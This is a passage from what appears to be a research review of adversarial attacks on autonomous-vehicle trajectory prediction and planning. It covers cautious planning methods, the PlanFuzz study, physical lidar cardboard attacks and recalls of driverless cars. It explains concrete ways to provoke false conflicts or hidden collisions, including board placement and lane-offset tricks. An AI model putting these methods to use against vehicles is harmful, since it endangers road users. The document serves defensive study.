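If the forecast leaves out the real manoeuvre, even the worst-case planner can't account for it. Cui and colleagues likewise say that contingency planning is safe only if the predicted futures include unlikely events.

When a predictor draws its futures at random, an attack can remove a future from the forecast just by making it less likely. If a cut-in has a probability of 0.7, the chance that six independent samples all miss it is less than 0.1 per cent. If an attack lowers the probability to 0.2, the chance rises to $0.8^6$, or about 26 per cent. The worst-case planner in the first table was safe only because the cut-in stayed on its list. With six random samples, it would miss the danger in about a quarter of forecasts. With 15 samples, the chance of missing the cut-in falls to 3.5 per cent, but it rises again to 46 per cent if the attack lowers the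 cut-in's probability to 0.05.

An attack can also shift all the predicted futures at once, because the predictor computes them from the same altered history. This may have happened to Wayformer in the *STEP* experiments, where even the closest of its six paths was off by more than 10 metres on average. Smoothing of the trajectories may explain part of that error.

Adversarial training might create a different problem, in which the predicted futures remain varied but no longer depend on what the other car is doing. Cao, Xu and colleagues illustrate the risk with a generative model trained to complete images of handwritten digits from their top-left quarter. When they added adversarial noise to that quarter during training, the model learned to ignore the quarter and produced the same digits whatever it was given. A motion predictor with the same fault could give a planner many plausible paths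 that have little to do with the car in the next lane. Cao, Xu and colleagues include normal data in their own training method and limit how far the attack can change the network's internal signals, partly to prevent this.

Even a complete forecast may contain too many futures for the planner to consider. In an overtaking scene in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026), each of four vehicles has two possible intentions, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. The planner lets its plans for these futures separate at several different times. It completed the manoeuvre safely, while a version with one branching time didn't finish within the simulation. But even with a cap on computation, the planner took a median of 2.14 seconds to solve each planning problem, whereas Cao and colleagues' planners had to replan every half second. Six possible paths for each of the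 four vehicles would give 1,296 combinations.

Designers therefore have a strong incentive to make planners drop some futures. A few combinations are safe to drop because they can't happen together, such as both streams of traffic driving through a four-way stop at once. But if a planner drops futures with a low predicted probability, an attacker only has to push the real manoeuvre's probability below the cut-off. MPCC is an extreme case because it keeps only the most probable path for each road user. CoPlanner evaluates plans for the short-term developments it has retained, which suggests that it discards others, and an attack might influence which ones it discards.

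Adding variety to the predictions for its own sake can even make driving worse. Cui and colleagues compared a standard generative predictor with two versions designed to produce more varied futures, using the same expected-cost planner and without any attack. The collision rate was 8.5 per cent with the standard predictor and 14.6 and 17.1 per cent with the more varied ones. With the worst of these, the ego vehicle covered only 21 metres on average, compared with 56 with the standard predictor. Cui and colleagues argue that such methods vary the forecasts for road users that don't affect the ego vehicle, or add variations that make no difference to its plan.

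LookOut instead rewards futures that call for different plans, such as one in which a car cuts in and another in which it stays in its lane. Removing that reward raised the collision rate from 7.9 to 11.0 per cent. These futures should also be more useful against an attack, because they are meant to cover differences such as a false or hidden cut-in. But the predictor still bases them on the observed history, which the attacker can alter.

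## Do cautious planners prevent the harm or change its form?

Cautious planners do both. A planner that leaves room for forecasting errors avoids some of the collisions that missed conflicts would cause, but an attacker then needs a smaller error to make the ego vehicle brake or wait unnecessarily. The balance between these effects under attack is unknown because none of the studies discussed here varies a planner's caution while keeping the attack the same. The evidence comes from safety formulas, tests of cautious planners without an attacker, and one detailed study of attacks on overcautious planning rules.

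### Larger gaps

The simplest precaution is a margin $m$, the minimum distance the planner keeps from every forecast position. If the forecast is wrong by $e$ metres, the true distance is still at least $m-e$, so a missed conflict can end in contact only if $e$ exceeds $m$. But the margin also makes the planner react to cars that are no threat. If a car will really stay $g$ metres away, an error of just over $g-m$ is enough to trigger a reaction.

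Two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes have about 2 metres between their sides:

| Margin (m) | Error that can hide a collision (m) | Error that can create a false conflict (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 0.5 | over 1.5 |
| 1.2 | over 1.2 | over 0.8 |

When Zhang and colleagues attacked six consecutive forecasts on Apolloscape, the forecasts moved sideways by 0.95 metres on average. An error of that size could hide a collision only with the smaller margin, and could cause a needless reaction only with the larger one. A margin of more than 2 metres would make the ego vehicle react to every car beside it, even without an attack.

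### Limits based on what a car could do

A planner can also ignore the forecast and avoid every position that another vehicle could physically reach, called its reachable set. After time $t$, a car that can accelerate at up to $a$ in any direction can be as far as $\tfrac12 at^2$ from where it would have been at a constant velocity. If $a$ is 8 m/s², that is 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two. An attack on the predictor doesn't affect this planner, because the reachable set depends only on the other car's current position and velocity.

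Such a planner can hardly drive in traffic. A car 2 metres to the side can hit the ego vehicle in 1.4 seconds if it accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², so the ego vehicle could never travel next to another car for long. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) make the same point in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* about a car with others on every side. That car cannot rule out a collision whatever it does, and it will end up in that position on any road with more than two lanes.

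### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Their alternative, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), replaces the physical worst case with a reasonable one. The ego vehicle must never cause an accident and must be able to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others, but it need not prepare for everything that another driver could conceivably do. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

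$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+ .$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at up to $b_{\max}$ without warning. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ until it responds, and then it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

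Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 5 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 7.5 + 0.25 + \frac{16^2}{10} - \frac{15^2}{16} \approx 19.3 \text{ metres}.$$

The formula doesn't use a forecast, so an ego vehicle 19.3 metres behind can still stop in time if the predictor wrongly expects the car in front to keep its speed. But the rule does depend on the measured distance. If the sensors overestimate the gap by 20 per cent, as in one of Ganiuly and colleagues' tests, a measured gap of 19.3 metres is only 16.1 metres.

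The rule sets a minimum level of caution, so a planner that obeys it can still brake needlessly for a lane change that exists only in the forecast.

An attacker can also exploit the rule without deceiving the predictor. When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the ego vehicle, after its response time, to brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If a car cuts in 15 metres ahead at the same speed, the ego vehicle in the example has to brake for about a quarter of a second and loses 1.2 m/s. If the designers had assumed that cars can stop instantly, it would have to brake for a full second and lose 5 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that with an unlimited $b_{\max}$, the ego vehicle must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic flow impossible. They want regulators to set the parameter values.

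According to *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024), the safety proof also requires every road user in the scenario, not just the ego vehicle, to meet the RSS constraints. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker who brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ or cuts in recklessly. RSS might correctly assign blame for the resulting crash, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

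### A separate emergency brake

RSS can back up a planner that does use forecasts. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the main software drives until the distance falls below the RSS minimum. A simpler controller then takes over and brakes, and the main software resumes once the distance is clearly safe again. Because the switch depends on current positions and speeds, an attacker who fools only the predictor can't disable it.

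Some emergency brakes activate later, which limits how much they help at high speed. Suppose the predictor expects a stationary truck to pull away, and the emergency brake slows the ego vehicle at 8 m/s² once the time to collision falls to 1.2 seconds. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the vehicle starts braking 18 metres from the truck and needs 14 metres to stop. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), it starts braking 30 metres away but needs 39, so it hits the truck at about 43 km/h, which is much better than hitting it at full speed but still a serious crash.

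This kind of backup has more trouble with a car that turns or cuts in across the ego vehicle's path, because the car's current position may look harmless until the last moment. In the left-turn attack by Schumann and colleagues described earlier, the predictor still forecast a safe turn 1.2 seconds before the collision. An emergency brake also can't help with false conflicts, because it can add braking to the main planner's decision but can't cancel a needless stop.

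### Margins from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a margin from a predictor's past errors. Engineers run the predictor on $K$ recorded scenes that it has not trained on and note the error $R$ in each one. To cover the next error with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, they set the margin to

$$C = \text{the } \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil\text{-th smallest of } R^{(1)},\dots,R^{(K)} .$$

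With 99 scenes and a target of 90 per cent, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the next scene is the same kind of scene as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the smallest 90. The method works for any predictor, but a bad one needs a wide margin.

The argument requires the calibration scenes and the new scene to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the history that produces the largest error they can. The new error then tends to rank near the top, and the 90 per cent guarantee no longer applies. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, note that adversarial attacks often make the prediction sets miss the truth much more frequently than intended.

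Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tested a milder violation, without an attacker, in *When Environments Shift*. They simulated an ego vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two other vehicles, one coming towards it in its own lane. They changed the other vehicles' speeds and destinations in ten steps, so that their movements differed more and more from the calibration data. When the ego vehicle planned only once, margins based on the original data led to frequent safety violations. Replanning reduced collisions even when the margins often failed to cover the true paths. Collisions happened only when another vehicle ended up well outside its predicted region.

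Their remedy is to widen the margin:

$$C^{\text{rob}} = C + \Delta(r),$$

where $r$ is a limit on how far the new distribution of errors may differ from the calibration data, and $\Delta$ is the extra distance needed to allow for that. With the extra distance, the planner was almost perfectly safe in all ten environments and the margins reached their 90 per cent target. Rahaman and colleagues could estimate $r$ from a sample of the new traffic. Ordinary traffic provides no such sample for an attack, so engineers would have to assume a limit on what the attacker can do.

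One way to do this is to attack the calibration data too. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) found that a suitable attack during calibration keeps coverage close to its target across a range of later attack strengths. The ego vehicle would then keep the wider margin on every trip, including the vast majority in which nobody attacks it. If attacked calibration scenes raised the 90th smallest error from 1.2 to 3 metres, the ego vehicle could no longer drive alongside a car in the next lane.

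Research on image classifiers has found a similar problem. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), the prediction sets still contained the right answer under strong attack, but only because they had grown to include nearly every possible class. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attacker who tries to make the set as large as possible. In driving, the equivalent would be an attack that widens the margin until the ego vehicle has nowhere to go. This might work if the margin adapts to traffic, but couldn't if it is fixed in advance. Rahaman and colleagues adjust their margin to the average sideways speed of nearby vehicles. An attacker could influence that average by weaving slightly within a lane, though the study did not test this.

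Even a change in the ego vehicle's own driving can invalidate the margin, because other drivers react to the change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) therefore adds distance to the margin each time the planner changes, based on how much the change could alter other road users' paths.

### The freezing robot problem

Rahaman and colleagues' safety guarantee also requires that the planner can find a path outside all the margins at every step. If the margins cover the whole road, no such path exists and the guarantee doesn't apply. The planner then needs a fallback, most likely stopping.

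Trautman and Krause described this difficulty in 2010 for robots moving through crowds, and it became known as the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a cautious robot reserves all the space each pedestrian might move into. In a dense crowd, these areas join up and block every route, even though a person could walk through easily.

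Even perfect forecasts of each pedestrian's path might leave the robot no gap, because people only make room once someone starts to move through. A planner that doesn't expect this cooperation will stop or take a long detour. A self-driving car trying to merge into dense traffic faces the same problem, and an attacker may only have to close the one gap that the planner still considers safe.

Later methods reduce freezing but are mostly for robots on footpaths and indoors. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians would trap a robot and steers it around that area, and reports over 80 per cent less freezing in difficult scenarios. A car in a single lane usually can't go around a crowd the way a small robot often can.

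### *Too Afraid to Drive*

Overcaution can stop a car even when every forecast is right. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that would make a self-driving car stop permanently, brake suddenly or give up a manoeuvre it needed to make. They attacked the planner's rules rather than the predictor. Their tests gave the planner the true type, size and shape of each object, and many of the objects were cardboard boxes or parked bicycles, whose future positions are trivial to forecast.

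One example is a width check in Apollo. The planner keeps 0.4 metres from stationary objects on either side and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining space is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 metres wide by default. If someone puts a box just outside each edge of a 2.7-metre lane, the planner calculates 2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 metres of usable width and stops the car, although the lane is empty.

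Wan and colleagues built a tool called PlanFuzz to find such flaws automatically. To define when stopping is unjustified, they wrote a list of rules based on ordinary driving norms. For instance, a car should keep following its lane if all boxes and bicycles are off the road and no other road user is heading towards the lane. PlanFuzz places objects at random and moves any that break these conditions to the nearest permitted position. If the planner stops anyway, PlanFuzz has found a flaw.

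Random placement alone is slow because the planner's output doesn't show how close it is to stopping. PlanFuzz therefore uses the planner's code to measure how far each placement is from triggering the stop. For the width check, this distance is the width of the free space minus the width of the car. The tool keeps the closest placements, alters and recombines them, and tests the new ones. Starting from scenes where a flaw was known to exist, it found one in 46 seconds on average, compared with 208 seconds without the distance measure. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

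Wan and colleagues tested Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware in eight driving situations and found nine flaws. The flaws in Apollo 5.0 were also present in version 6.0.

| Situation | System | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo, Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Cars in other lanes | Emergency stop |
| Changing lane | Apollo | A car following closely | No lane change |
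| Passing an obstruction | Apollo | A vehicle parked beyond it, or a box off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Stop sign | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |

The lane-change flaw can be triggered by a very small movement. Apollo treats the target lane as occupied if the side of a nearby car is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. A car 2.11 metres wide in the middle of a neighbouring 3.55-metre lane meets this condition. In a 3.6-metre lane, the attacker only has to drive 5 centimetres off centre. The attacker can then keep following the ego vehicle and block every lane change it attempts.

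They also ran one attack of each type in a simulator with the complete driving software. Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two boxes beside an empty road and was still there half an hour later. To test with real sensor data, they recorded a manual drive past a box and a bin beside a marked lane, then ran Autoware's planner on the recording. It output a stop decision in every frame.

This is strong evidence that the flaws exist in those programs, but it doesn't show how often ordinary traffic would trigger them or whether commercial driving software has them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, notes that these attacks depend heavily on specific maps, rules and planner settings.

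One of the nine flaws was probably a programming error. The other eight came from overly large safety distances or from rules that made the planner too quick to treat a road user as about to get in its way. Reducing those distances might make the planner less safe, and Wan and colleagues found no simple fix.

### Collisions against needless stops

The main argument for caution is that a stop is usually safer than a collision. After a needless stop, the driver behind may still react in time, and the planner can get a better forecast and drive on.

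This depends on how fast the traffic is moving and what is behind the ego vehicle. In the earlier example of a needless stop, the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the car behind brakes equally hard after 1.5 seconds. A loaded lorry might manage only 4 m/s². At two other speeds, these are the gaps needed to avoid hitting the ego vehicle:

| Speed | Car behind (m) | Lorry behind (m) |
|---|---|---|
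| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 15 | 19 |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 38 | 64 |

Many drivers on a city street will have enough room, but few lorry drivers on a motorway leave 64 metres. Wan and colleagues also warn that a stopped car can push other traffic into the oncoming lane or block the exit of a fire station.

An attacker can also make needless stops far more common than they would be by chance. Suppose a wider margin prevents one direct collision per 1,000 encounters but causes 50 needless stops, and one needless stop in 100 ends in a rear-end crash. In normal traffic, the margin prevents one collision and adds half a rear-end crash on average, a clear improvement, especially if the rear-end crashes are milder. If an attacker can cause a needless stop in every encounter, the margin adds 10 rear-end crashes per 1,000 encounters. The attacker can also choose where the stops happen, such as at a motorway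 exit. A planner's safety record in ordinary traffic is therefore little help in judging whether its level of caution is right under attack.

Existing experiments don't show whether cautious planners prevent the harm or change its form. Cao and colleagues ran two planners under the same type of attack, but those planners differ in much more than their caution. Rahaman and colleagues varied the margin in the same traffic, but included no attacker and no vehicle behind that could hit the ego vehicle. *World Models as Adversaries* warns that training a planner against hostile drivers can make it overly conservative, but its hostile cars are real obstacles rather than false forecasts.

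Replaying one fixed set of attacked forecasts to the same planner with several margins would help measure the trade-off. The results would have to separate direct collisions, rear-end collisions and time spent blocking the road.

Planners may be able to avoid part of the trade-off by making the safety distance depend on speed, as Wan and colleagues suggest, since a slow car needs less room. The car that stopped for two boxes could then creep between them, while a faster car would keep its full margin. This would help most with permanent stops at low speed and less with false conflicts on a motorway, where the margins would stay wide and a sudden stop is most dangerous.

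## What has been shown on real vehicles and public roads?

Researchers have caused a real test car's software to make wrong forecasts, but they measured the resulting plans, not braking or collisions. The evidence that wrong forecasts can lead to real crashes comes from driverless cars in ordinary traffic. In four US recalls between 2022 and 2025, the manufacturers linked collisions to a wrong forecast of another vehicle's motion.

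### Cardboard beside a parked car

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Lou, Zhu and colleagues placed cardboard around a parked car and drove a test car past it. Laser pulses reflecting off the cardboard add points to the lidar scan, which can shift or turn the box the detection software draws around the parked car. If the box jumps 1 metre between two readings half a second apart, the parked car seems to be moving at 2 m/s, and the predictor may forecast that it will pull out.

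To decide where to put the cardboard, the researchers first calculated which error in the parked car's perceived position and heading would bring its forecast path closest to the ego vehicle's planned path. They then looked for places where the cardboard would produce roughly that error. They concentrated on the latest position in the car's history because predictors depend on it most. With no positions altered, Trajectron++'s forecast path was on average 6.3 metres from the planned path. Altering the oldest of five positions reduced this to 6.1 metres, and altering the latest reduced it to 2.7 metres.

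The test car had a 32-beam lidar and a satellite receiver accurate to a few centimetres. The parked car was a Tesla Model 3, and two A3-sized boards stood next to it on tripods. Lou and colleagues planned the attack from a drive at 5 km/h, then drove past again at 5 and 10 km/h. They counted a trial as successful if the planned path moved by more than 1 metre on average.

| Condition | Successes, parked car on the left | Successes, parked car on the right |
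|---|---|---|
| Calculated positions, 5 km/h | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Calculated positions, 10 km/h | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Best positions from a brute-force search, 5 km/h | 3 of 5 | – |
| Best positions from a brute-force search, 10 km/h | 3 of 5 | – |
| Random positions | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Boards moved by 0.1 m, 5 km/h | 3 of 5 | – |
| Boards moved by 0.3 m, 5 km/h | 1 of 5 | – |
| Boards turned by up to 30°, 5 km/h | 5 of 5 | – |
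| Test car 1 m further left, 5 km/h | 2 of 5 | – |
| Test car 1 m further right, 5 km/h | 3 of 5 | – |

The attack worked in 18 of the 20 main trials. The trials with cardboard in random positions are a useful control because they show that cardboard near a car isn't enough to change the plan. In one of these control trials, the software wrongly forecast from real sensor data that the parked car would drive off to the left of the ego vehicle, but that path posed little threat and the error had little effect on the plan. All 20 main trials used the same two layouts, so they can't show how often the attack would work on other streets.

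Lou and colleagues recorded sensor data on each drive and ran the detection, prediction and planning software on it afterwards. In the successful trials they describe, the software usually planned a sudden stop and in one case a lane change, but the car never carried out those plans. Wan and colleagues' test with a box and a bin had the same limitation. Even if the test car had braked, we would have learned little about the danger because the speeds were so low. At 10 km/h, braking at 6 m/s² stops a car in about 0.6 metres, and a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of only about 4 metres.

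The parked car doesn't move, so the attack leaves the real traffic unchanged, unlike an attack that requires adversarial driving. But the attack changes the parked car's perceived position as well as its forecast, and the planner uses both. Giving the planner the false position with a forecast that the car will stay parked would show how much of the change in the plan comes from the forecast.

### The 63 per cent "collision rate"

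Lou and colleagues also report a collision rate of up to 63 per cent, based on simulated objects added to 100 recorded nuScenes scenes. This is the share of cases in which the parked car's forecast path overlapped the ego vehicle's planned path. The parked car never moved, so each overlap is a false conflict, not a crash.

They then checked how the plans changed, using a smaller search for object positions. More than half of 400 plans turned into what they call a sudden brake, a sudden acceleration or a lane change. The threshold for sudden braking was low, because a plan only had to fall 2 metres short of the normal one. A car falls 2 metres behind over three seconds by braking at less than 0.5 m/s², which few passengers would notice.

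The attack is also limited in practice because the attacker needs the car's detection, tracking and prediction software, and because the effect fades once the car has passed the chosen point. Lou and colleagues expect that a car braking there may resume normal driving in the next frames.

Checking the parked car's heading gives some protection, because the attack often makes the car appear to reverse direction between two frames. Replacing these impossible headings cut the overlap rate from 40 to 25 per cent. Running the detector five times with random parts switched off cut it to 18 per cent, but took much more computing. Adversarial training of the predictor helped least, leaving the rate at 35 per cent.

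### Making the false forecast last

In 2025, Yu, Han and colleagues, in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, tried to mislead several forecasts in a row. They calculated a separate error for each of five consecutive frames and then searched for object positions that would produce the whole series. Their results come from 50 recorded nuScenes scenes with simulated cardboard. This is how their attack compared with Lou and colleagues' method over four consecutive forecasts, ending at the point that the attack was designed for:

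| Forecast | Overlap, Lou and colleagues' method | Overlap, Yu and colleagues' method | Average shift in plan, Lou and colleagues' method (m) | Average shift in plan, Yu and colleagues' method (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three frames before | 26% | 38% | 1.08 | 2.33 |
| Two frames before | 10% | 58% | 1.41 | 4.05 |
| One frame before | 24% | 52% | 3.76 | 2.98 |
| At the chosen point | 42% | 64% | 1.19 | 2.39 |

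The newer attack caused more overlaps at every step. But one frame before the chosen point, the older attack shifted the plan further, despite causing fewer than half as many. So even a count of false conflicts, which is closer to the driving decision than ADE, doesn't reliably show how much the plan changes.

The overlap rates are also noisy. When Yu and colleagues varied the number of candidate solutions in their search, the rate at the chosen point was 64 per cent with 10 candidates, 44 per cent with 15 and 68 per cent with 20. The drop to 44 per cent is almost as large as the new attack's advantage over the old one at that point. The average over all four forecasts, 53 per cent for the new attack and 26 per cent for the old, is better evidence that the new attack lasts longer.

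If the frames are half a second apart, as in nuScenes' annotated data, the four forecasts cover 1.5 seconds. In that time, a car braking at 6 m/s² would slow by 9 m/s, or about 32 km/h. But the ego vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the planner decides, so the test can't show whether the car would have kept braking.

Yu and colleagues found that the older attack stopped being a threat if the ego vehicle passed only 10 centimetres from the planned point. On the real test car, the older attack still worked in five of ten trials after a shift of 1 metre. The two tests used different scenes and measures of success, but the difference is a reason for caution in judging either attack's reliability from simulation. The newer attack had an overlap rate of 26 per cent against AgentFormer, a predictor it wasn't designed for, which was about the same as the older attack's 28 per cent.

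### Recalls after a wrong forecast

A manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States reports the defect and the fix to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For driverless cars, the fix is often a software update to the company's own fleet.

The first case, from June 2022, involved Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (Cruise, 2022) describes a Cruise car turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. An oncoming car was doing about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise car forecast that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other car went straight on instead and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. The crash injured two people (Shepardson, 2022).

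The Cruise car braked because it falsely predicted a conflict, and it created a real one by stopping where the other car was about to go. A backup safety feature called the reflexive planner triggered the braking. The emergency brakes described earlier react only to current positions and speeds, but this feature depended on a forecast, so the wrong forecast affected the backup too. Police put most of the blame on the other driver. Cruise stopped making such left turns until it had updated the software in all 80 cars in July. According to Cruise, the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

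In March 2023, another Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car had detected both halves of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop, but then the rear half hid the front. The software forecast that the hidden front would keep moving and pull the rear along with it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. Cruise's chief executive said the car hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h), according to Claims Journal (2023). Cruise updated the software in 300 cars two days after the crash and reported no other collisions from this fault.

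A planner might notice a hidden lane change from the other car's current position before the forecast changes, as suggested earlier. The bus crash shows that a planner can't always be relied on to catch a conflict this way. The car missed the conflict even though the rear of the bus was directly ahead and slowing.

In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup truck in Phoenix. A tow truck in the central turning lane was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of the pickup was in the Waymo car's lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the risk of such a collision to a wrong forecast of the towed vehicle's motion, but doesn't specify the forecast path or whether the car braked. In a separate statement, Waymo (2024) blamed the persistent mismatch between the directions the two trucks faced.

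A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, nobody was injured and the damage was minor. Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January. The second collision suggests that an unusual vehicle can cause the same error in multiple cars that run the same software. An attacker might therefore need to find only one such weakness to affect a whole fleet.

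The most recent of the four cases is an April 2025 crash in Las Vegas involving a car from Amazon's Zoox. Another car crept out of a driveway towards the Zoox car's lane and stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car will continue into the lane. According to Carrier Management (2025), the Zoox car slowed and steered right, but the other car stayed where it was and the two collided. Nobody was injured. Zoox paused its driverless cars, found that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, and updated all 270 affected vehicles within nine days of the crash.

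The Zoox car hit the car whose movement it had mispredicted, whereas the main danger of a false conflict is usually a collision from behind. It had steered as if that car would keep moving, presumably to pass behind it. A planner that also accounted for the car stopping might have slowed down without committing to one side.

These four are a minority of the problems that lead to recalls. In another 2025 recall, Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the fault was losing track of a person lying next to a stationary or very slow car. Three recalls from 2026 also concern other problems:

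- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into motorway construction zones, because the software failed to recognise the zones or gave priority to avoiding other hazards.
- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.
- Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers a failure to detect heavy smoke.

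A fourth recall from 2026 is more closely related to forecasting. In August, the self-driving company Avride recalled 223 driving systems that might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding to other vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Failing to predict a conflict could cause this, but so could a fault in detection or planning, and it is unclear from NHTSA's description which was responsible. These four recalls are not a complete list for the year.

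### Investigations of hard braking

NHTSA has also investigated driverless cars that braked hard for no good reason, and wrong forecasts were a possible cause in at least one case. In December 2022, it opened an investigation after three reports of rear-end collisions in which Cruise cars had braked hard. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), which covers 1,194 cars, lists three possible causes. The software might wrongly forecast the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, the sensors might be less precise at such short range, or the software might respond wrongly to a perceived risk ahead.

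Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), an earlier version of the same filing, counts eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may be related. It doesn't specify how many involved a wrong forecast. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. After making software changes that included prediction, it filed the recall to close the investigation.

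Zoox's March 2025 recall for hard braking is harder to classify. According to NHTSA, Zoox acknowledged that its software may have reacted too cautiously and "incorrectly anticipated a collision". That sounds like a false conflict, but an accurate forecast combined with too large a safety margin could produce the same braking. Zoox says that in one of the crashes, its test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist next to it, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake hit the vehicle from behind.

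NHTSA linked Zoox's cars to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users (a category that includes motorcyclists). Three of the collisions caused injuries. Needless braking can therefore be serious even when the car itself hits nobody, and this matters when weighing needless stops against collisions. Zoox had updated all affected vehicles by November 2024.

### Why recalls can't give a crash rate

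The recalls show that a wrong forecast can lead to a crash on a public road, but not how often. People have no reason to report a forecast that is wrong by 10 metres but doesn't affect the driving. To estimate how dangerous a forecasting error is, we would also need to count these harmless errors.

Cruise's 2022 filing comes closest to such a count, with one crash of this kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic, but it doesn't give the number of wrong forecasts. If the predictor misjudged an oncoming car in one turn in 100, it made about 1,240 errors for one crash; if it did so in one turn in 10,000, it made about 12. The crash rate per turn is the same in both cases, but an error in the second case is 100 times as likely to end in a crash.

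The filings also don't give the size of the forecasting errors in metres, so they can't show whether larger errors led to worse crashes. The explanations come from the manufacturers. When Cruise concludes that new software would have avoided a crash, it relies on its own analysis, and the filing doesn't include the data outsiders would need to check it.

None of the filings that attribute a crash to a wrong forecast describes a deliberate attack. This is weak evidence about whether attacks happen, because recall reports describe defects, and a driver who deliberately misled the predictor might look like any other erratic driver. Someone could easily repeat some of the behaviour that preceded these crashes on purpose, such as creeping out of a driveway and stopping. But in all four forecasting cases, the manufacturer finished updating the software within about five weeks, so an attacker who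 copied one of these crashes would soon have needed to find another weakness.
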